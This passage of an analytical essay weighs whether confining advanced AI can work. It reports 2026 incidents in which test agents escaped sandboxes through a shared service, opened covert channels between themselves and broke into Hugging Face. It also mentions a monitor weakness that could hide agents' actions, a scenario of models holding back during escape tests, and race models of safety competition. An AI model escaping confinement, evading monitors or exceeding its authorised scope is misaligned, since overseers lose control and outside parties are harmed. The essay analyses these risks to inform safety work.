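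This is weaker evidence that a machine could escape than it may seem. The circuits received signals but did not send any to an accomplice. The search could rewire the transistors directly, and it got a score for every attempt. Layzell had also deliberately relaxed the design constraints that engineers normally use to suppress this kind of behavior in digital chips. A program on an ordinary processor has much less freedom, and it may get no feedback on whether a signal got through. A metal cage like the one the oracle paper recommends would have blocked the signals, but designers would include one only if they had already thought of radio.

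### The departures of 2026

By 2026, AI agents had escaped from real test environments, so developers no longer had to rely on analogies. "Escape" usually meant something narrower than it does in Vinge's essay, however. A sandbox contains the computer an agent acts on, while the model itself normally runs elsewhere. An agent that leaves the sandbox can act on other people's systems, but it has not necessarily copied itself anywhere.

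In April, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview model had gained broad access to the internet after a simulated user told it to escape from a sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July the company's models got out of a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to real organizations' systems during evaluations that were connected to the internet by mistake. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google and Meta traced incidents of their own to similar misconfigurations.

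Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported that OpenAI's agents got out again in September, after the company had improved its test security in response to the July attack. On October 16, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that the company had rated two of four further incidents as critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. On November 6, Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*, described a research model's attempt to reach the internet.

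Ten days later California sued OpenAI. AndreyEx's *Калифорния подала в суд на OpenAI*, a Russian-language account of the suit, says the state alleges at least 80 episodes in which the company lost control of agents during tests. "Loss of control" covers more than leaving a sandbox. One example in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* is an agent that wrote scripts for secretly copying outgoing email but never ran them.

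### Ordinary faults

These events may show that the boxes were badly built. The agents at Anthropic, Google and Meta that were accidentally connected to the internet had no sealed enclosure to break out of. Meta said that its incident did not involve a sandbox escape.

OpenAI's sandboxes were better, and the company says their design did not fail in July. The technology news site The Stack reports that the agents exploited a flaw in an internal service that OpenAI had let them reach so they could install software. Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI told The Stack that the connection was unnecessary, because the agents could have asked people outside for the software, and those people could have put it somewhere the agents could read but not change. He also asked why OpenAI had not used a data diode, which lets data pass in only one direction. He called this standard practice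 in high-security tests. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, likewise blames a single shared component that had broader access than it needed.

The monitoring was also poor. OpenAI dates the first unintended internet access to May 26, and a team inside the company noticed some of this activity in late May. But the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how serious it was, and the alert that exposed the intrusion came on July 19, 54 days after the first access. A keeper who noticed and understood that access on the first day could have stopped everything that followed.

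The best evidence for this reading comes from outside testing of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that the model was highly capable of escaping from sandboxes with known vulnerabilities or misconfigurations, but failed to find any new way out of a properly configured and fully updated one. This was a single evaluation of an early version, and Anthropic calls the external results a lower bound on the model's abilities, because it kept improving as it was allowed to produce more text.

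### Weak machines that got out

The other reading is that if these systems could get out, a superintelligence certainly will. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is among those who take the events as a warning. Hindustan Times quotes him asking how people can keep power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves.

The escapes that followed the repairs support this reading. In early July, OpenAI's security team blocked a known route and rebuilt the affected service, still without understanding the wider problem. Agents were back on the internet by July 8. The company made larger improvements after the Hugging Face attack, but agents had escaped again by late September. Each repair may have been inadequate for ordinary reasons, but a series of ordinary mistakes may be all a clever system needs to escape.

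The July agents also found covert channels, communication paths that nobody had designed. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they worked out how to exchange messages and began to share discoveries and divide up the work. In the seL4 example, the equivalent would be several copies of the machine, each in its own partition, finding a way to communicate through a service they were all allowed to use.

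Nobody had told the agents to leave, either. OpenAI found that they were trying to succeed at their test and rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (about 22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they went on because they wrongly believed the grading program would also check how they had found it.

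This is evidence for the kind of escape that Vinge called incidental, and it weakens the reply that a machine might have no wish to leave. A confined superintelligence that tries harder and takes more risks as its task gets harder would be most dangerous on the questions people most want to ask it. OpenAI could presumably train models to give up sooner, but then it would be relying on the machine's character as well as on its confinement.

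These cases still do not justify conclusions about superintelligence. The July agents beat an enclosure with a shared service, an indirect connection to the internet and little effective monitoring, which provides little evidence about a machine in a bunker with no network. Anthropic points out that the model in the April case did not show that it could reach its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or any internal systems, which had further protection.

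On the evidence so far, the first reading explains the individual failures better, but it doesn't explain why the connections were there. OpenAI's agents needed software to do their work, and letting them fetch it was faster than having people deliver it. People who want useful work from a confined system will always have reasons like this to open some connection to it.

### Laboratories for dangerous germs

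People have long experience of containing things that could kill many people. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous viruses keep the air pressure inside lower than outside, so that air leaks inward. They filter the air that leaves, treat the waste, and make staff wear sealed suits and take a chemical shower on the way out. These laboratories are useful even though no virus is supposed to leave, because researchers want knowledge from them.

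The record of containing dangerous pathogens is good but not perfect. In 1978 smallpox virus from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked in the same building. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright site in England, probably through leaking drains, and infected cattle nearby. Not all of these places met the highest standard of containment, and better rules followed the accidents.

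This history gives some support to both readings. Careful engineering keeps very dangerous things inside for years at a time, which counts against the idea that all containment is hopeless. But drains still leaked after decades of experience, and a superintelligence, unlike a virus, might look for leaks. Like Drexler's assemblers, germs are also easier to contain than an AI, because an AI's output can itself be the danger.

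Biologists can also usually choose the level of containment before they start, because they know roughly how dangerous a virus is. But developers learn much of what a new AI model can do by running it, so they have to choose an enclosure before they know which one it needs. If a virus gets out of a laboratory, doctors can isolate patients and sometimes vaccinate the people around them. It isn't clear what comparable measures there would be after a superintelligence escaped.

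### A test that could separate the readings

Engineers could test the two readings by keeping the enclosure fixed and changing the machine. More reports of failures in leaky sandboxes will not settle the matter, since both readings predict them. For the test, engineers would build the best box they could, with no shared services, a one-way data link, up-to-date software and constant monitoring, and list every connection they knew about. Then they would put increasingly capable models inside, tell each to get out, and give each the same generous amount of time and computing power. A second sealed enclosure around the first, with nothing valuable in it, would limit the harm if a model got out of the first.

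If the failures of 2026 were ordinary faults, the escape rate should stay close to zero as the models improve, and any escapes should go through listed connections that engineers can repair or remove. If the failures depended on the models' capability, the rate should rise even though the box stays the same, and some models should get out by paths that were not on the list. Unlisted paths would be more worrying, because repairing the known connections would not close them. The test would have to use real hardware, since a simulated box would contain only the channels its designers had thought of.

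The outside test of Claude Mythos Preview was a small step in this direction, and repeating it with later models in the same sandbox would be an easy way to start. Engineers would need many failed escape attempts to learn much about how secure the sandbox is. If a model fails to escape 300 times in a row, and the attempts are independent, they can be about 95% confident that its chance of escaping is below 1% per attempt. Showing with the same confidence that the chance is below one in a million would take about three million failed attempts in a row.

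A model might also hold back during the test, as Babcock and colleagues feared, in which case a low escape rate would reveal little about the enclosure's security. Engineers could partly check for this by planting flaws of known difficulty and seeing whether the model used them, but a model that suspected a trap could ignore those too. Engineers also could not safely extend the series to a superintelligence, because the test itself would cause a disaster if the outer enclosure also failed. They would have to stop at a weaker model and guess how the trend continued.

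## Whether a confined machine would lose to unconfined rivals

A developer who knew how to confine a machine securely might still choose not to. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped through a service that let them fetch software quickly, and a company that keeps such a service can expect to work faster than one that removes it. Vinge's argument against built-in rules also applies to confinement, because restrictions that make a machine safe also make it less capable, and competition favors the more capable machine.

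Vinge's objection holds only if safe restrictions make a machine much less capable and competition leads developers to drop them. If the restrictions reduce capability only slightly, developers gain little by dropping them. If they reduce it a lot, developers might still keep them because the law requires it, because they fear an accident, or because their rivals are far behind.

### Tools that advise and agents that act

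In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen (2016) gives the reasons that Vinge left out. He was answering Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who wanted advanced AI to work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. A tool, in this sense, works out which action would be best and reports it, while an agent also carries it out.

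Gwern expects agents to win partly because people are slow. If a person overseeing a trading program accounts for half the time each decision takes, no improvement to the program can more than double the speed of the whole process. The person may also begin to do more harm than good. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By around 2007, Gwern writes, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

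He also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a machine that can act can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, became about as good as a professional by learning to predict the moves in human games, then better than any human by playing against itself. The difference is starker with a robot arm. A program that could only study a recording of random arm movements would learn little about gripping, because the recording would contain almost no successful grips. If the program controlled the arm, it could try its best guess, see what happened and try again.

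Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to just answer questions. He notes that the agent has to learn when to hold back. That condition matters a great deal for confinement, because a machine that is still learning when not to act will sometimes act when it shouldn't, and people would build a box to contain those mistakes.

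His argument about intelligence works much better against tools than against confinement. AlphaGo played against itself inside a computer and could have done so with no outside connection. Most of the actions on Gwern's list are also internal, such as choosing which data to study or how long to work on a problem. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes a recent example, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 designed quantum circuits in a closed loop. The model proposed a circuit, an automatic evaluator scored it, and the model tried again with no human input between rounds. Such a loop can run without an outside connection. Some of the circuits were at least ten times as efficient as published ones.

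Confinement puts a machine at a greater disadvantage when it has to learn from something its keepers can't put inside the box, such as patients, customers or a stock market, or when people want it to do a job rather than explain how to do it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that companies are making their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

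The tool itself might recommend that its owner let it act. *Tools want to become agents* imagines asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with its owner's resources, which include the tool. If a hospital asks how to shorten its waiting lists, the best plan may well be to let the machine run the appointments. That advice would be honest and helpful, but following it would end the machine's confinement.

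### When checking is the slow part

How much a restriction sets a machine back against its rivals depends on what else takes time. Suppose chemists need nine weeks to design a molecule and one week to review the design for dangers. A machine cuts the nine weeks to a few seconds, so the work takes one week with the review instead of ten. A rival that skips the review has its molecule almost at once, so the review seems to remove nearly all of the machine's advantage.

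But a molecule must pass clinical trials before it becomes a medicine. If the trials take six years whatever anyone does, the careful company finishes after six years and a week. The week of review makes the company about 0.3% slower and may save it from a failed trial.

Vinge's claim about capability therefore looks right for trading, hacking and some kinds of warfare, where a decision takes effect within seconds and the person checking it is the main delay. It looks much weaker for developing drugs or building bridges and power stations. AI research is probably the case that matters most. Much of it is software, an experiment can start as soon as somebody has designed it, and whoever works faster gets a better machine for the next round of research.

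### What OpenAI's controls cost

OpenAI has published some figures on how much its restrictions slowed its research. Hindustan Times' *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* reports that on July 21, 2026, the company announced it was accepting lower "research velocity" in exchange for stricter controls. It gave details on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, and had then let each kind of work resume only when it met the new rules. It had also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The company wrote that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". *Path to Astra* (2026) says that a large training run stayed on hold until August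 28.

Much of this came from moving work into safer environments, which only has to be done once, but monitoring uses computing power for as long as the work continues. OpenAI estimates that its automatic monitors use roughly 20% as much computing power as the work they watch, though this varies a lot between tasks. With a fixed supply of chips, a company that used to get 100 hours of work would now get about 83. It could make up the difference by buying a fifth more chips. By comparison, Vinge's patient masters ran their prisoner for only 158 seconds a month, which cut its running time by a factor of about 16,000.

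Cutting off internet access did not stop OpenAI's work either. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, repaired the flaws they found, and resumed training on October 1 with internet access barred.

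These figures probably understate the burden of safety, because Vinge meant restrictions strict enough to work. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, reported in October that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The figures also come from the company itself, and none is based on a comparison of the same research with and without the controls. They cover only present systems, and nobody knows what it would take to monitor a superintelligence, whose reasoning the monitors might not be able to follow.

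### Reliability as a capability

A restriction can also make a machine more useful. Someone who has to watch an agent constantly gets less out of it than someone who can leave it alone. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, who suggests judging AI the way people judge airlines, by whether they run on time and don't crash. An airline that skipped maintenance might save money for a while, but it would lose its passengers once they found out.

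OpenAI's tests of its Astra model give some support to this reply. The company took the hardest tasks from the hacking test behind the July attack and planted tempting targets nearby, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests in one simulated setting. Astra was a much better hacker but never tried, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately, so restraint improved along with ability. However, a model that recognized the trap might have behaved just as well. The improvement also may not have carried over to the next version. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

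Reliability answers Vinge well only as far as the owner's interests go. In July the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, not their owner's.

### A race with five teams

Vinge's other claim, that competition favors the less restricted machine, has a simple mathematical form. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled several teams racing to build the first AI, on the assumption that the first one will be extremely powerful. (Stuart Armstrong also worked on the oracle designs.) In the model:

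- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e.

The letter e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

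Suppose there are five teams, μ is 2, e is 1 and nobody knows how capable anyone is. All five start with a safety level of 0.9. One of them considers cutting its level by 0.01. This raises its chance of winning by 0.01/μ, or 0.005. Winning is worth 0.9 and losing is worth nothing, so the team gains 0.0045. But it already had a one in five chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, which reduces its expected payoff by 0.002. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team cuts its precautions, and the other four do the same.

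They go on cutting until the gain and the cost are equal. That happens when 0.005 × s = 0.002, so s is 0.4. In general,

s = μ / (en),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. At that level no team can do better by changing its own precautions, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is now 60%.

The teams have made themselves worse off by their own standards. Each still has a one-in-five chance of winning, but a win turns out well only 40% of the time, so the race is worth 0.08 to each team. It would have been worth 0.2 if all five had stayed at total safety. A team that became more careful on its own would only make another team more likely to win.

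### What the teams know about each other

The result changes if the teams know how capable they are. When each knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks, because they have little chance of winning otherwise. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its caution depends on its lead over the second. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.5 and enmity is 1. If the leader sets its safety level at 0.5, the second team could overtake it only by dropping its own to zero, which would make a disaster certain, so it doesn't try. If the leader chose 0.8, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.3, and it would prefer that small chance of success to letting a rival succeed. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore its lead divided by the enmity.

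The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In all these cases, fewer teams and less enmity make the race safer, and knowledge makes it more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found the effect of knowledge surprising. But they also found that adding teams can reduce the danger slightly when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team that gambles is unlikely to beat several others. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

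The model supports Vinge only under certain conditions. In it, two teams that know nothing about their capabilities take every precaution, even when each regards the other's victory as a disaster. Competition becomes dangerous when there are many teams, when they dislike one another, or when they gain a lot by cutting corners.

The model also assumes much of what Vinge needed to prove, because safety can only lower a team's score. A reader commenting online on the paper by Armstrong and colleagues objected that teams would have to be safe in at least some respects for their AI to be effective in the real world. If so, the first precautions might raise the score, and only the stricter ones would lower it. Teams in the model also choose only once and then find out whether they have caused a disaster, whereas real developers can see a smaller failure and change course.

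### What the developers did in 2026

In the model, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows, and one decision in 2026 fits this almost exactly. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models improve. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

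In July, 1,171 people at leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. The signers were in much the same position as the five teams, who would all do better at a safety level that none of them can adopt alone without falling behind.

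The companies nonetheless slowed down alone several times, which a strict reading of Vinge would not predict. Anthropic released a safer version of its most capable hacking model in June, and a manager there called the release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused some of its training in August and most work on its most capable models in September, and said that the September pause hurt it competitively. On November 30 Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay.

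These steps were limited, however. OpenAI's reinforcement learning pause lasted two weeks, and the September pause was over by October 1. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during its delay, which will make up for some of the lost time, and that it had raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing eleven days before the announcement, so it could afford to wait. Still, dozens of its engineers have moved from making models more capable to making them safer, and more than 100 other employees are following. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

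Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. This slows the research in which checks set a company back the most. If a company trained four such models a year, the wait would keep the newest one out of that research for 56 days. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. At 90 days, the same company could use its newest model for this research only about five days a year, so no company would want to adopt that rule by itself.

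Agreements between the companies have produced less. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12. On September 29 they signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), published on December 2, reports that the eleven weeks since the September appeal had brought no new laws and no real enforcement. By then the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had appealed again for common limits. OpenAI asked for standards that would keep careful companies from losing out to faster ones.

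Outsiders have reasons to be wary of these appeals. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow. If he is right, strict rules would help the biggest developers beat their smaller rivals, and the restricted machines would win, which is nearly the opposite of what Vinge expected.

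The record seems to support a weaker claim than Vinge's. Competition has not made these companies abandon caution, and they added precautions after July. But their pauses have lasted only weeks, Anthropic made its promise to pause depend on its lead, and both companies say they cannot go much further unless others do too. Despite competition, a company might well spend an extra month making a superintelligence safe to use, but nothing that happened in 2026 suggests that it would wait ten years.

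### A lead to spend on safety

Drexler hoped that a "leading force" would use its head start to take precautions. In the race model, the lead needed for total safety depends on the enmity between teams. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, the leader must be ahead by at least 1. Among fully informed teams, the chance of that is about 3% with five teams and 25% with two. If enmity is 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough, and the chances rise to about 24% with five teams and 56% with two.

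Drexler's hope is reasonable in a race between two developers who could tolerate each other's success, but poor in a crowded and hostile race. To improve these conditions, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that teams merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims. They acknowledge that hiding capabilities makes the race safer in their model but also makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

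A lead is also temporary. Drexler expected the leading force to use its lead to build active shields, and a developer with a confined superintelligence would need a similar goal, such as a reliable way to check the machine's answers. Otherwise its rivals would catch up, and the developer would be in the same position with less time.

### Changing the rules of the race

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to remove the most dangerous machines from competition. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that the worst risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He would let companies keep building systems that lack at least one of these, such as a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, or a passive oracle, which may be general and intelligent but doesn't act by itself.

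His plan has four parts. Developers would have to report how much computation they use. Governments would cap it, starting at 10^27 operations in total for the computation behind any model's output and 10^20 operations a second for a running system. The makers of systems with all three dangerous properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for any harm even if they had not been careless. Regulators would license systems in tiers, and the most capable would need safety guarantees before anyone built them. The speed limit applies to the fast mind in Vinge's house, while the limit on total computation is aimed more at qualitatively better minds.

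Liability is Aguirre's best answer to Gwern's economic argument, because it can change which machine is more profitable. Suppose an agent would earn a company $100 million a year more than a tool, but has a 1% chance each year of doing $20 billion of damage. The company will build the agent if other people bear the damage, but it will build the tool if it has to pay, because the expected damages are $200 million a year. This stops working when the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay, as it would with a superintelligence. Aguirre therefore also proposes making executives personally liable, criminally in some cases, and letting judges order a halt.

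A law like this would give a confined question-answering machine an advantage over its unconfined rivals, instead of leaving it to compete with them on speed. It would not make the machine as capable as an unconfined agent. Aguirre admits that people would wait longer for cures, and calls this "a real cost", but he thinks narrow tools in the hands of human scientists could deliver most of what people want. He points out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. He also admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent.

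### Whether someone else gets there first

Vinge argued that any law forbidding a technology only ensures that somebody else gets it first. Aguirre partly agrees, writing that people can generally evade a ban in one country by moving to another. He concludes that the limit on superintelligence has to be international, and that at least the United States and China would each have to decide that they don't want superintelligence.

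Aguirre thinks his plan could be enforced because very few companies can supply the hardware. ASML makes the lithography machines needed for advanced AI chips, TSMC manufactures most of the chips, and a handful of other companies design them. The chips could also carry locks. Inspectors could check a chip's approximate location by timing its reply to a message. If it returns a signed reply within two milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometers of the sender, because no signal travels faster than light. Other locks could limit how many chips work together, or switch them off unless a regulator kept renewing their license. Controls on large clusters would miss a superintelligence that arose from a network of small computers, which is how Vinge later expected one to arise. But the developers of 2026 train their models on enormous numbers of specialized chips, which makes Aguirre's plan more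 practical than it would have seemed in 1993.

The controls would weaken with time. Aguirre cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable systems, in five years developers could match today's performance with about 1% of the computation, and governments would have to lower the cap a hundredfold to keep performance at the same limit. He accepts this and says the plan would provide valuable time.

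It is harder to say whether governments would want the limit. Aguirre observes that armies have chosen not to breed cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although they probably could. He concedes that the record of preventing major powers from getting a technology they strongly want "isn't great", and he hopes to change what they want. Vinge assumed that whoever gets the machine first gains an economic and military advantage. Aguirre replies that nobody would control a superintelligence, so a race between the United States and China would only decide "which nation superintelligence gets first". A government that believed this would have no reason to cheat. Huamani and Chan report that the White House does not want the United States to lose its edge over China, so it evidently does not believe Aguirre's argument yet.

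Vinge also treats the order of arrival as the only thing that matters. If a treaty kept everyone from building a superintelligence for fifteen years, and a country then broke it and built one, researchers would have had fifteen years to work on confinement, even though somebody else got there first.
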